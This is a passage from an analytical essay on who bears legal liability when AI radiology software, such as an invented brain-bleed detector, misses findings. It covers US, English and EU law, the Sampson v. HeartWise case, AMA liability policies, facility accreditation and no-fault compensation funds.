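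The patient's best claim against the radiologist is in variant (a), where the radiologist dismissed a correct mark. The defence could argue that streaks from bone fool competent readers and that most of the software's marks are false, but the software had outlined the bleed on the screen. In variant (b), where both the software and the radiologist missed the bleed, breach depends on how visible it was. If most competent radiologists would have seen it, the software's clean result does not by itself excuse the radiologist. If most would have missed it, the radiologist wasn't negligent and owes the patient nothing.

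No radiologist was careless in variant (c), the delay in the queue, or variant (d), the autonomous report, so the patient's claims would be against the hospital and the developer.

Hospitals can be liable for the negligence of staff they employ, which covers (a) and (b), and for their own negligence in installing, staffing or monitoring a system. In the United States, the first kind of claim is weaker when the radiologist belongs to an independent practice, because the hospital can argue that it did not employ them.

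A patient can lose a claim for lack of causation even when the carelessness is obvious. Suppose that prompt treatment saves 60 of every 100 such patients from brain damage, and treatment four hours later saves 35. Of the 65 patients whom late treatment fails to save, prompt treatment would have saved 25, or 38%. English courts, and American courts that follow the traditional rule, require proof that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury, so all 65 patients would lose, including the 25 whom the delay harmed. The invented case assumes better odds, but in many real delays the patient may bear the loss, whoever was at fault.

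### Suing the developer in the United States

A patient can sue a developer for negligence or under product liability law. A product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. Every copy of the bleed detector is the same, so the patient would mostly challenge its design or warnings.

The developer may first argue that software is not a product. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability defines products as tangible property, as the malpractice insurer Indigo notes in *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice*. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reports that courts have therefore been reluctant to apply product liability to software. In one non-medical case, a court dismissed design claims because it did not regard algorithms as products and thought liability might infringe free speech. A bleed detector should be an easier case,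 since the FDA already regulates it as a device and a mark on a scan looks little like speech. But the question remains open in many states, and the developer can make the patient spend money arguing it.

Most states also expect the patient to describe a reasonable and safer alternative design. The obvious candidate is a lower threshold, which in the example hospital halved the missed bleeds but added many false flags. The developer could argue that the extra false flags would cause radiologists to miss more bleeds overall, and the patient would find it hard to disprove this without a trial of both settings.

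Causation is also hard to prove here. Mello asks what would have happened without the AI if doctors who use it do better than doctors who don't. A tool can help patients on average and still cause one patient's injury, but the injured patient has to prove that it caused hers. The mammogram experiment by Taib and colleagues gives a rough idea of the odds. Of the cancers the software missed, readers caught 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with it. Readers using the software therefore overlooked 61 of every 100 such cancers. If it never helped anyone find a cancer it had missed, they would have caught 32 of those 61 without it. That is 52%, barely over the legal threshold, and it comes from only 14 cancers. The estimate is too weak to rest a case on, but it suggests that a claim based on automation bias isn't hopeless.

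Claims that the developer failed to warn face a different obstacle. In most states, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary". The developer would therefore not have to tell the woman that its software misses one bleed in ten if it had told the professionals, as it presumably did in its FDA-reviewed labelling. The rule protects only a company that gave an adequate warning, so it would not help a developer that knew a scanner upgrade had doubled the misses and kept quiet. It is also unclear who the intermediary is when the notice goes to a hospital's IT department and the radiologist on the night shift never sees it.

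Mello raises the more basic question of whether a developer owes the patient any duty when a human makes the final call. If courts decide it does not, the radiologist's final responsibility would itself protect the developer from liability to the patient.

### When federal law blocks the claim

Federal law can also stop a patient's claim before a jury hears it, through what lawyers call preemption. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court treats an award of damages under state law as such a requirement.

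How far federal preemption shields a device maker from state-law claims depends on the device's route through the FDA. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied preemption to a device with premarket approval, for which the FDA examines safety and effectiveness in detail. Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder* explains that a patient injured by an approved device can usually sue only over a "parallel" duty, meaning a state duty that matches a federal one. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through the less demanding 510(k) route. Mello and Guha write loosely that preemption covers certain "cleared" devices. Nearly all imaging AI has clearance, not approval, so its makers start with the weaker defence.

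Makers of class II devices may have a preemption defence, because some courts have treated the special controls on these devices as federal requirements that displace state law. *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, a 2024 case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, concerned a glucose monitor that the FDA had authorised through the "de novo" route for new types of device. The plaintiff said that the monitor failed to alert her to dangerously low blood sugar and that she crashed her car at 65 miles an hour. Among existing cases, this is about the closest to an AI tool missing a bleed on a scan. The court held that federal law preempted claims about the monitor's safety and effectiveness, according to Tauber (2024), who writes for a defence-side blog. But it allowed her to replead her claim about warnings, which could survive preemption if she alleged the right facts, according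 to a second post by Tauber (2024).

*Dickson* also shows that a printed warning may do little to prevent the use it warns against. The guide included a warning that pregnant women should not use the monitor, but the plaintiff's doctor advised her to switch to it during a pregnancy, and she did. The doctor had received more than $145,000 from the manufacturer between 2019 and 2022.

Other courts disagree. In *Desch v. Merz*, the court found the special controls for another de novo device too general to count as requirements for that particular device, according to FMG Law's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process*. *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?* (Simon, Shachar and Cohen, 2024) notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled on de novo devices and predicts that it would reject preemption.

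Courts could rule either way on whether federal law preempts state claims over imaging AI. Triage software also began as a de novo device, and its special controls are now in the federal regulations, which helps the manufacturer argue for preemption. A court in Utah has found preemption even for a 510(k) device with special controls. But the imaging controls mostly tell companies what to test and disclose, and do not prescribe how many bleeds a detector must find, so a state jury could find a detector unsafe without obviously contradicting them. Preemption therefore looks more like a risk to the patient's claim than a defense the developer can rely on. The answer will affect many products, since radiology is one of three fields that account for most of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

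### The heart-screening case in Alabama

Mello and Guha discuss an Alabama case in which a patient died after software classed a heart test as normal. The case concerned family doctors, and the software apparently applied fixed protocols, so it isn't about imaging AI. But the developer argued, as critics expect AI companies to, that the doctors had the final say.

The facts come from the Alabama Supreme Court's opinion of 26 May 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, which Justia publishes. Joshua Sampson's father died at 56 of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended a clinic in Albertville that used the HeartWise screening programme under licence. Sampson, then 29, went there in August 2015 and had its full set of tests, including a limited ultrasound of the heart.

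Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas. HeartWise staff typed them into the company's software, which labelled each result normal or abnormal, and no doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. The ultrasound result came back normal. One of the clinic's two owners, both family doctors, testified that he had read the EKG but that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. At a follow-up visit in September, a nurse practitioner told Sampson in effect that he was healthy. On 5 October he collapsed at home and died. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital thickening of the heart muscle.

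His widow sued the doctors, their clinic and HeartWise. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, and the Supreme Court reversed part of that judgment:

| Claim | Result on appeal |
|---|---|
| Negligence, against the doctors and the clinic | Revived, because they had never asked the trial court to rule on it |
| Fraud, against the clinic | Failed, because nothing showed that its posters and brochures had changed Sampson's decision |
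| Negligence, against HeartWise | Failed for several reasons |
| Fraud, against HeartWise | Revived, because a jury could find that Sampson had relied on its website |

The licence was important to the third result. Under clause 2.4 the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and HeartWise compared its programme to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets. The court agreed that it was the doctors' role to read the scans, make the diagnosis and decide on a referral.

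The court did not hold that the clause protected HeartWise from every negligence claim, and it accepted that HeartWise would be responsible for entering data correctly and having accurate protocols in the software. The widow had not alleged a failure in either, and her experts had not testified to one. Her cardiologist said that the programme suited people in their fifties, that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it, and that HeartWise was not at fault for this. The court added that the negligence she described was medical negligence, which falls under a state statute that both sides agreed did not apply to HeartWise.

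Later summaries simplify the decision. Bettelheim writes that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors, which omits both the other reasons and the revived fraud claim. The claim against the doctors went ahead on a procedural point, and two justices dissented on that point, but Mello and Guha say it went ahead on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's output. The Supreme Court found nobody liable and sent the surviving claims back.

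The woman in variant (b) would do better to allege that the detector itself was inaccurate than to accuse the developer of failing to diagnose her bleed. The developer could answer the second claim, as HeartWise did, by saying that diagnosis is the radiologist's job. She should also find an expert who could say why the detector should have marked her scan, and keep the brochure. HeartWise's most serious remaining problem was its own advertising, which promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".

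### Other software cases, and what contracts can shift

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injury from software, inside and outside medicine. Few of the decisions involved AI, and courts did not seem to distinguish it from older software. Plaintiffs often lost because they could show that the software had failed but not how or why. Proving how or why a neural network failed is hard, because even its developer may be unable to explain a particular miss.

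Some of these plaintiffs did better. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled a medication when they hadn't. A patient could make a similar argument if a detector showed a large green tick on every unmarked scan. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients accused a hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. The court saw the software's function as administrative, so the patients could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. Sorting a worklist also looks administrative, so variant (c) might be treated as ordinary negligence too, and the case would then be about how the hospital managed its queue.

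Contracts determine how hospitals and developers divide the cost of errors. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to demand clauses under which the developer pays for errors in the software's output and the hospital pays for those caused by poor installation or misuse. They think hospitals can get such terms because many developers are competing for their business. This is probably true for large hospital systems, but a small radiology practice may have to accept the developer's terms. Terms for consumer chatbots can be very one-sided. According to *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, OpenAI's terms put any use of ChatGPT's output at the user's sole risk, which should concern radiologists who use it to edit reports.

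A contract between a hospital and a developer does not normally take away the patient's right to sue, because she never agreed to it. In *Dickson* the manufacturer tried to enforce an arbitration clause that the patient had accepted in its app. The court refused, because the manufacturer had not told her on the screen that the terms covered injuries from the device.

Courts have added little on radiology since. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) cites experts who say few established precedents show how AI changes malpractice liability in fields like radiology. The law firm report *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, from HLC, likewise finds no clear framework in claims against AI developers. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, is more confident, and told Bettelheim that courts around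 the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. That may be the trend for AI in general, but radiology differs from consumer chatbots because a radiologist stands between the AI and the patient.

### England and Wales

Fotheringham and Smith (2024) argue in *Accidental injustice* that clinicians in England and Wales would probably be held solely negligent for harm from software defects. They reason that the clinician is legally closest to the risk of harm, and that judges can extend negligence only in small steps. Developers would then profit when a product succeeds without sharing the cost when it fails, which also weakens their incentive to make it safe. Lawton and colleagues make a similar argument, and both are predictions not based on any decided AI case.

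The English test for breach of duty gives doctors some protection. Berz explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) that under *Bolam* (1957) a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. A radiologist who follows national guidance will usually have strong evidence of reasonable care, so a good official protocol for reading with AI could protect radiologists more than any general statement about responsibility.

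*Bolitho* could also count against them. Berz notes that courts have been willing to call it indefensible not to refer a patient for tests when the harm was unlikely but serious. In the example hospital, one unmarked head CT in 172 contains a bleed. A judge might well call skimming such scans illogical, even if most radiologists did it, because a missed bleed can be fatal.

Berz argues that opaque software need not leave the clinician worse off. If a party fails to keep or disclose information it controls, existing case law allows a court to infer that the information would have hurt that party's case. A court could therefore draw this inference against a hospital that never logged the detector's output, or a developer that refused to explain a known weakness. But this helps only against a defendant who is already in the case. A patient who can win against an NHS hospital has little reason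 to pay to sue a software company as well, especially under product liability rules that may not cover software.

"Solely negligent" is probably too strong for variants (c) and (d), where the hospital is the obvious defendant. It is plausible in (b), although the hospital would normally pay the damages for its employee.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 defines software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, so as of early December 2026 it governs no claims. A detector already in use stays under the 1985 directive, whose application to software is disputed, unless a later change is substantial enough to make the detector a new product.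 Patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new rules to apply, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties.

Under the directive, the patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to rebut it. The recitals list innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of such complexity.

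Two other provisions bear on premise 4. A company's liability to the patient is not reduced because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so in variant (b) the developer of the defective detector couldn't deduct a share for the radiologist who also missed the bleed. The developer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient. It may still seek contributions from others afterwards under national law, so the radiologist's side could end up paying some of the cost.

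Defect remains the difficult element to prove. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a detector's instructions state that it misses one bleed in ten, a single missed bleed doesn't obviously make it defective. The claim is much stronger if an update doubled the miss rate, since the company remains responsible for defects that arise after sale from software updates within its control. A hospital's upgrade of a scanner made by another company would be harder to classify.

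The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but has since withdrawn it. Radiologists probably lost little from the withdrawal. Berz notes that the proposal assumed ordinary negligence law would have no special difficulty with cases where a clinician acts on AI advice. She thinks that was wrong, because clinicians can't be expected to question correlations that nobody can see.

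### Which variants leave the developer out of reach

The developer needs no protection from liability in variant (a), because its software found the bleed. A patient could blame the company for the threshold that produced so many false marks, but that setting also helped to catch other people's bleeds.

Premise 4 is most convincing in variant (b). In the United States and England, the patient can sue the radiologist with one expert who points to the bleed, whereas a claim against the developer needs expensive evidence about the software and may fail on a question of law. Under the new EU rules, the developer loses several of those advantages but can still rely on its stated error rate. It is debatable whether this amounts to a shield, since a company that was truthful about an imperfect but useful product has arguably done nothing wrong. The complaint is stronger if the company knew that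 clean results made radiologists less careful and did nothing in the design to address it.

In variant (c), a licence clause about final decisions should help the developer less, because the radiologist had no decision to make while the scan sat unopened. The hospital is exposed to liability in all three systems. Its best protection is that the patient may never learn that other scans went ahead of hers, or that nobody was checking how many bleeds the triage software failed to flag.

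The premise is weakest in variant (d). *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* proposes holding the developer liable for an autonomous tool that a hospital uses correctly, and the clinician liable for an assistive one. No court has adopted that as a general rule, but the market has moved in the same direction. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* reported in 2019 that an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease had its own malpractice insurance. Selling software as an aid therefore saves the developer money in another way, because the physician's insurer covers much of the risk.

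### Insurers, employers and the doctor's record

Sheppard, a commentator quoted in AJMC (2026), says that software companies have little exposure and leave individual practitioners "holding the bag". But practitioners rarely end up paying claims themselves. American radiologists in private practice have malpractice insurance, and hospitals usually cover those they employ. When a doctor at a federal veterans' hospital makes a mistake, the federal government takes the doctor's place as defendant. In England, NHS hospitals pay claims through a state-run scheme to which they contribute. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have schemes that compensate many injured patients without requiring proof that a doctor was careless.

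Damages mostly pass through the radiologist to an insurer or a public budget, and from there to other radiologists through their premiums or to taxpayers. The developer may still escape its share, which is a fair complaint, but the loss then falls on the hospital or the insurer, which has the money and lawyers to pursue the developer for a contribution. An individual radiologist is in real financial danger mainly when an award exceeds the policy limit or the policy doesn't cover the claim. MDedge quotes advice that physicians who use AI should check whether their existing insurance would cover a claim involving it.

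Sometimes the patient bears the loss. Radiology Business' *Radiologist dodges $5M malpractice verdict* (2026) describes a case without AI in which a patient accused a Toledo radiologist of missing an abdominal blood clot. A jury awarded $5 million, but a state cap on malpractice damages protected the radiologist from the award. Where such a cap applies only to claims against health providers, the patient's lawyer has a reason to look for an AI developer to sue, despite the obstacles.

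A malpractice claim can affect a doctor's record even when insurance pays it. In the United States, an insurer or hospital that pays a claim on behalf of a named doctor must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check before letting a doctor practise there. This applies to settlements and verdicts of any size, but doctors who pay out of their own pocket don't have to report the payment. Licensing boards and future employers also commonly ask about past claims, and a board can open its own investigation whatever the outcome of the civil case. In Britain, the General Medical Council can investigate a radiologist even after the hospital has compensated the patient.

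These personal consequences depend on choices that have little to do with fault. If the patient's claim names only the hospital, and the hospital settles on its own behalf, the data bank receives no report about the radiologist. If the claim names the radiologist and the insurer settles for a small sum to avoid a trial, the data bank keeps a report on the radiologist, even if most colleagues would have missed the same bleed.

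## Arguments for a finally responsible radiologist, and proposals to share the burden

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, took the position that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, under the headline *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* on its website. It also called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient. These positions are hard to combine, because doctors would keep the final say but pay less often when their decisions are wrong.

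A radiologist can have final responsibility for a reading without owing damages for every error in it, so final responsibility is compatible with sharing the burden. But the usual arguments for a finally responsible radiologist assume that the person who decides would also face consequences for a mistake.

### The case for one responsible reader

An injured patient needs someone who can explain what happened, and a signed report identifies that person. In the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Philip Bernard, who chairs a committee on health technology and AI, argues that replacing physicians' decisions with those of autonomous agents would break down the relationship between patient and physician. This argument is weaker in radiology than in family medicine, since most patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan.

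A more practical argument is that dividing responsibility can leave a patient with nobody to hold to account. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, warns that the parties to a lawsuit over AI may blame one another, and that their contracts may already have shifted liability among themselves. A patient with a claim against one doctor avoids most of these problems.

However, the patient needs one place to bring a complaint, and whoever receives it need not bear the loss. A hospital could fill this role, and it has better records of the software than any radiologist does. The name on the report can also mislead the patient, as in variant (c), where the triage software left the scan in the queue for four hours but the radiologist named on the report read it correctly.

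Supporters of the present arrangement also say that it gives the radiologist a reason to check, since someone who may have to defend a report will presumably read more carefully than someone whose signature is a formality. This is probably true of a radiologist tempted to glance at a clean result and sign, but less so of the experienced NHS readers who overlooked more cancers when they read with software that had missed them. Nothing suggests that those readers were lazy, and a stronger motive can't correct a lapse in attention that the reader hasn't noticed.

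Legal liability also doesn't reliably encourage radiologists to check AI output. Mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who overruled a correct AI than on one who agreed with a mistaken one, so fear of a lawsuit encourages agreeing with the AI at least as much as checking it. An insurer or employer normally pays the damages. Much of a radiologist's reason to check must therefore come from elsewhere, such as the risk to their licence, the opinion of colleagues and the wish not to hurt anyone, and most changes in who pays would leave those motives in place.

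### Clinical context and the power to refuse

Brady and colleagues argued in the 2024 joint statement that people's understanding of the clinical context helps them recognise an inappropriate AI result. The AMA's chief executive made a similar point in June 2026, asking for decisions to be guided by a physician who knows the patient's needs (Physicians Practice, 2026).

The invented bleed detector shows how much a patient's history can matter. Across all the hospital's head CTs, 5% show a bleed, and about one unflagged scan in 172 contains one. Suppose that 15% of older patients who take blood thinners and have hit their heads have a bleed, and that the software is as accurate for them as for everyone else. Of 1,000 such patients, 150 have a bleed. The software misses 15 of them and correctly leaves 765 clean scans unflagged, so one unflagged scan in 52 contains a bleed, more than three times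 the usual rate. A radiologist who knows about the injury and the blood thinners therefore has good reason to distrust a clean result, but a detector that uses only the images can't take that history into account.

Radiologists often lack the clinical context that is offered as a reason for their final responsibility. A request form may contain only the words "fall, rule out bleed", and the emergency doctor who wrote it knows far more about the patient than the radiologist does. Software is also gaining access to context, since Harrison.ai designed its drafting system to take in the patient's history and earlier reports. But that data can be unreliable. The AMA describes an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and Bettelheim reports the AMA's concern that the physician may be unable to verify those inputs. The need for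 context is a good reason to give the patient's record to whoever reads the scan, but it supports holding the radiologist finally responsible only in hospitals that do so.

The last argument is that a person who answers for a decision can insist on making it. Final responsibility therefore gives radiologists grounds to ignore the software's marks, rewrite its draft reports or refuse to use a tool they distrust. If the hospital or developer were responsible for the reading instead, it might reasonably want the software's result to stand unless the radiologist could justify a change.

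In practice this authority is limited. An expert quoted by Law360 points to how a physician would fare under cross-examination after ignoring multiple alerts from a device. The same expert thinks the court will care mainly about whether the doctor departed from the standard of care, and less about whether automation bias or something else caused the departure. A radiologist has the authority to dismiss a mark but has to expect to be questioned about it if the mark was right.

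Some radiologists can't refuse to use AI. When a hospital runs triage software on every incoming head CT, the software has already affected the worklist before the radiologist starts reading. According to the Texas Medical Association, the AMA's June 2026 policy would require the AI tools it covers to operate at the direction of the treating physician. This would give that physician real power if hospitals complied, but the treating physician for a patient with a head injury is the emergency doctor, and neither that doctor nor the radiologist usually controls the worklist software.

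Physicians with the power to refuse also need information, because without it a refusal will often rest on little more than a hunch. The AMA's delegates adopted a second policy in June, under which the association will work with developers, regulators and specialty societies on standards for validating AI decision support and explaining its results. The AMA wants physicians to have information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust".

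### What each side stands to gain

Radiologists benefit from a rule that every scan needs a radiologist, as Brady and Neri admitted. Physicians also have an interest in keeping that rule while reducing their liability under it, and the AMA has pursued both for some time. In 2022 the federal health department proposed a rule on discrimination that would have made physicians liable for biased algorithms, and the AMA opposed that part. The final rule still required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, including AI.

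Developers gain from the present arrangement too. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user seems misguided, though he said one can imagine why manufacturers would be enthusiastic about it. But developers also want doctors to use their products. In its response to the White House's AI plan, the AMA wrote that worries about liability are a top issue for physicians and make them hesitate to adopt AI. A developer that loses sales for this reason might do better by accepting some of the liability and raising its price. Radiologists' interests are also mixed, since a profession that gives up the liability may find it harder to argue for keeping the work.

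### The AMA's October framework

In an earlier brief for state lawmakers, the AMA listed physician liability as one of three priorities and asked what liability, "if any", a physician faces for using an AI tool or for not using one. It answered more fully in an October 2026 issue brief, which assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. According to Vaidya's summary in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026), the AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm from clinical AI when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it.

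This is close to premise 2 of the charge, that the radiologist has little real power over some errors. The natural way to apply the framework to radiology would be to ask who could have prevented each error. The radiologist would answer for a careless reading, the hospital for an untested scanner upgrade, and the developer for an update that doubled the misses. Courts and legislators who adopted the framework would weaken premise 4, that parties with more control are shielded. They would also change premise 1, since an influential official position would then make several parties responsible for the result.

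The framework shouldn't much weaken the radiologist's reason to check the AI's output, because the radiologist stays responsible for the part they control. How much the patient is paid, though, can depend on whether liability is "joint and several" or only "several". Suppose a jury values her injury at $2 million and puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the hospital and 20% on the radiologist. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $2 million from any of them, and that defendant then has to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each owes only its own share, so she loses $1 million if the developer is a bankrupt start-up. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability, so dividing responsibility more fairly among the defendants could leave some patients with less.

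### Who indemnifies whom

Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the October framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the hospital in the example has signed a contract to indemnify the developer, the developer can pay the patient its $1 million and then recover that sum from the hospital. The hospital would bear the cost however the jury had divided the fault. A law against such clauses would therefore remove one of the developer's most effective protections at no loss to the patient.

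Some hospitals can get an indemnity in the other direction, under which the developer covers the hospital and its physicians for errors in the software's output. This addresses much of the financial concern in premise 4, but the patient would probably still name the radiologist in a lawsuit, and a payment on the radiologist's behalf could still be reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank. Developers are also likely to cover only cases in which the customer followed the instructions for use. In variant (b), where the software marked nothing and the radiologist saw nothing, the developer could argue that the instructions required a full reading of the scan, and that a full reading would have found the bleed.

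An indemnity also protects only as far as the company that gave it can pay. This is one reason for the AMA's proposal, adopted in November, that the law should require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Insurance would help a patient collect compensation if the developer went bankrupt, but it wouldn't help her win her case, because an insurer pays only when the developer is liable or the insurer decides to settle.

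### The call for a liability shield

The AMA went further in its November policy than in its October brief. Bettelheim reports that it called for federal and state legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA wants manufacturers and vendors to be held responsible, instead of the physician through a malpractice claim. If a hospital, health system, insurer or vendor requires a particular product, the AMA would make that party responsible for harmful errors.

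How much a shield would protect radiologists depends on the words "as intended". Makers of detection software generally tell radiologists to read the whole scan and not to rely on the marks, so a radiologist who skims unmarked scans isn't using the product as intended and would get no protection. Someone who reads properly and misses a bleed that most competent colleagues would also have missed was not negligent, and needs no shield. The shield would matter mainly for a radiologist who went through all the slices, as instructed, but missed a visible bleed because the clean result had made them less alert. That radiologist may still have fallen below the standard of care.

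The crumple zone criticism is most convincing for this radiologist, so the proposal is better targeted than it first appears. But courts would have trouble identifying such radiologists. One who skimmed the scan would claim to have read it carefully, and viewing logs would record how long the images were open but not how well anyone looked at them. A legislature could require the physician to prove proper use or the patient to disprove it. The first option would preserve much more of the physician's incentive to check.

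If a law protected physicians who reasonably followed an AI recommendation but did not mention those who reasonably rejected one, it would strengthen the legal incentive radiologists already have to agree with the software. A law that protected documented decisions in either direction would avoid this.

The main objection is that injured patients could find it harder to get compensation. A patient who can't sue the radiologist has to sue the developer, and Cohen warns that such a claim could be hard to prove. A patient's lawyer would therefore have good reason to oppose any bill that barred the easier claim against the radiologist before allowing one against the developer. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote a report on AI in health care with Cohen, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues. But appellate courts could take several years to settle a rule, which would do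 little for a patient injured this year.

Martin Hilbert, a University of California professor, supports the AMA's general aim. He told Bettelheim that different parties are responsible in different cases and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible". This is an argument for adding other defendants, but not obviously for removing the end user.

Hospitals and device makers each want someone else to do more. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because many systems are opaque and their flaws are hard to identify. This is reasonable for a flaw in the model itself, but much less convincing for a drop in accuracy after a scanner upgrade, which the hospital can detect by counting errors and the developer may never hear about. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants monitoring rules kept in proportion to risk. If lawmakers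 accepted both positions and the AMA's, an injured patient might find that no one had monitored the software and that she couldn't sue the doctor.

### Making the hospital answer

Institutional liability would make the hospital answer for the whole reading, including the software, the staffing and the radiologist's work. Public hospitals in Britain already come close to this in practice. In the United States it would mainly affect hospitals that use independent radiology groups, since those hospitals could no longer argue that the radiologist wasn't their employee.

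The best argument for the proposal is that a hospital can pay for safety measures that an individual radiologist can't. Suppose the example hospital paid for one more minute of reading on each of its 8,600 unflagged head CTs. That would take about 143 hours and cost roughly $36,000 at $250 an hour. In the earlier illustrative estimate, radiologists miss about 16 more bleeds on those scans with the software than without it. If the extra minute caught only four of these, the hospital would pay about $9,000 for each. If one missed bleed in ten led to a payment of $500,000, the average miss would cost $50,000, and a hospital that bore this cost would save money by giving its radiologists more time. These figures are invented, and real ones could be much less favourable, but a radiologist with forty scans waiting couldn't add the reading time in either case.

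A hospital that pays for errors would still have reason to make radiologists check AI output, through audits, reviews and hiring decisions. Some hospitals might do this badly and discipline whoever signed the report, so the radiologist would still be blamed, though not sued. Institutional liability would therefore address the liability sink, in which the radiologist bears the legal liability, more reliably than the moral crumple zone, in which the radiologist takes the blame. Patients would be well placed to get compensation, since hospitals rarely close and usually carry insurance. Two radiologists who own a small practice would gain nothing, because they are nearly the whole institution.

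### Accreditation for facilities that use AI

The American College of Radiology has moved some duties in the same direction without a change in the law. On December 1, 2026, it launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI, which Imaging Technology News describes as the first in the world. The programme will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027 and will cover regulated imaging AI and some software outside the FDA's device rules.

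The College will assess the facility, not the radiologist. It will look at how the facility governs its AI, protects security and privacy, integrates the software with its other systems, tests each tool locally before accepting it, trains staff and continuously monitors performance. Facilities must also keep an inventory of the AI they have deployed. These duties largely follow the recommendations in the College's practice parameter, but an outside body will now check whether facilities have carried them out.

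Local testing is difficult because it requires many scans and can still let a weak detector pass. A hospital where 5% of head CTs show a bleed needs about 1,000 scans to collect 50 bleeds. Suppose it accepts the detector if the software misses no more than seven of the 50. A detector that finds 90% of bleeds would pass about 88% of the time. One that finds only 80%, and so misses twice as many, would still pass about 19% of the time. A small facility might need a year to collect 50 bleeds. Hospitals therefore have good reason to keep monitoring the software after the test and to pool their results.

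The programme best answers the criticism of the present arrangement in cases where the individual radiologist is powerless, such as when a tool gradually loses accuracy or a triage tool leaves bleeds in the queue. It gives the facility the job of detecting these failures. It also weakens the hospital's practical protection in such cases, which is often that nobody kept count of them. A hospital with an inventory, a test report and monthly figures can't easily claim ignorance, and a patient's lawyer may ask for all of them. Some hospitals may therefore prefer not to collect the figures.

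The programme doesn't change who pays damages, and it leaves the radiologist responsible for the reading. It could weaken checking if radiologists trust software more in a certified department. The College also has an interest in the results, since its members run many of the facilities it will judge. Still, an external check with known criteria is better than the current situation, in which few departments seem to measure accuracy regularly.

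Accreditation might also stop being optional. American law already requires mammography facilities to be accredited, and Medicare pays outpatient providers for performing CT and MRI scans only if they are accredited. If Medicare or private insurers set a similar condition for AI, hospitals would have a financial reason to meet the College's criteria, and a hospital that ignored them would have trouble defending itself in court.

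### Pooling the risk

Lawton and colleagues suggested insurance schemes that would spread the cost between clinicians and developers. A bolder version would compensate patients from a common fund regardless of fault. The United States does this for vaccines, using a small tax on each dose to fund a federal programme that compensates people for certain injuries. They generally have to apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer.

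A fund for AI errors would need a levy on each scan. In the example hospital, 31 patients among 10,000 have a bleed that both the software and the radiologist miss. If a tenth of them suffer lasting harm and each receives $500,000, the fund pays about $1.55 million, or $155 per scan. That is a lot to add to the price of a head CT, partly because the fund would pay people who now receive nothing, including those whose bleed was too faint for any competent reader to see.

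Under such a fund, the radiologist would no longer be a liability sink, and premise 4 would be much weaker because the developer would pay through the levy. Compensation would be more certain than under any other proposal. But the fund could weaken everyone's incentive to be careful. If every developer pays $155 per scan, a developer that halves its product's misses saves nothing, so the levy would have to rise and fall with each product's record, which again requires someone to measure that record. Licensing boards would have to give radiologists a reason to check the AI's output.

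Deciding who qualifies would also be hard. A patient whose radiologist missed a bleed without AI has the same injury as the woman in variant (b), and it isn't clear why the fund should pay only one of them. The Nordic schemes avoid that problem by covering medical injuries in general.

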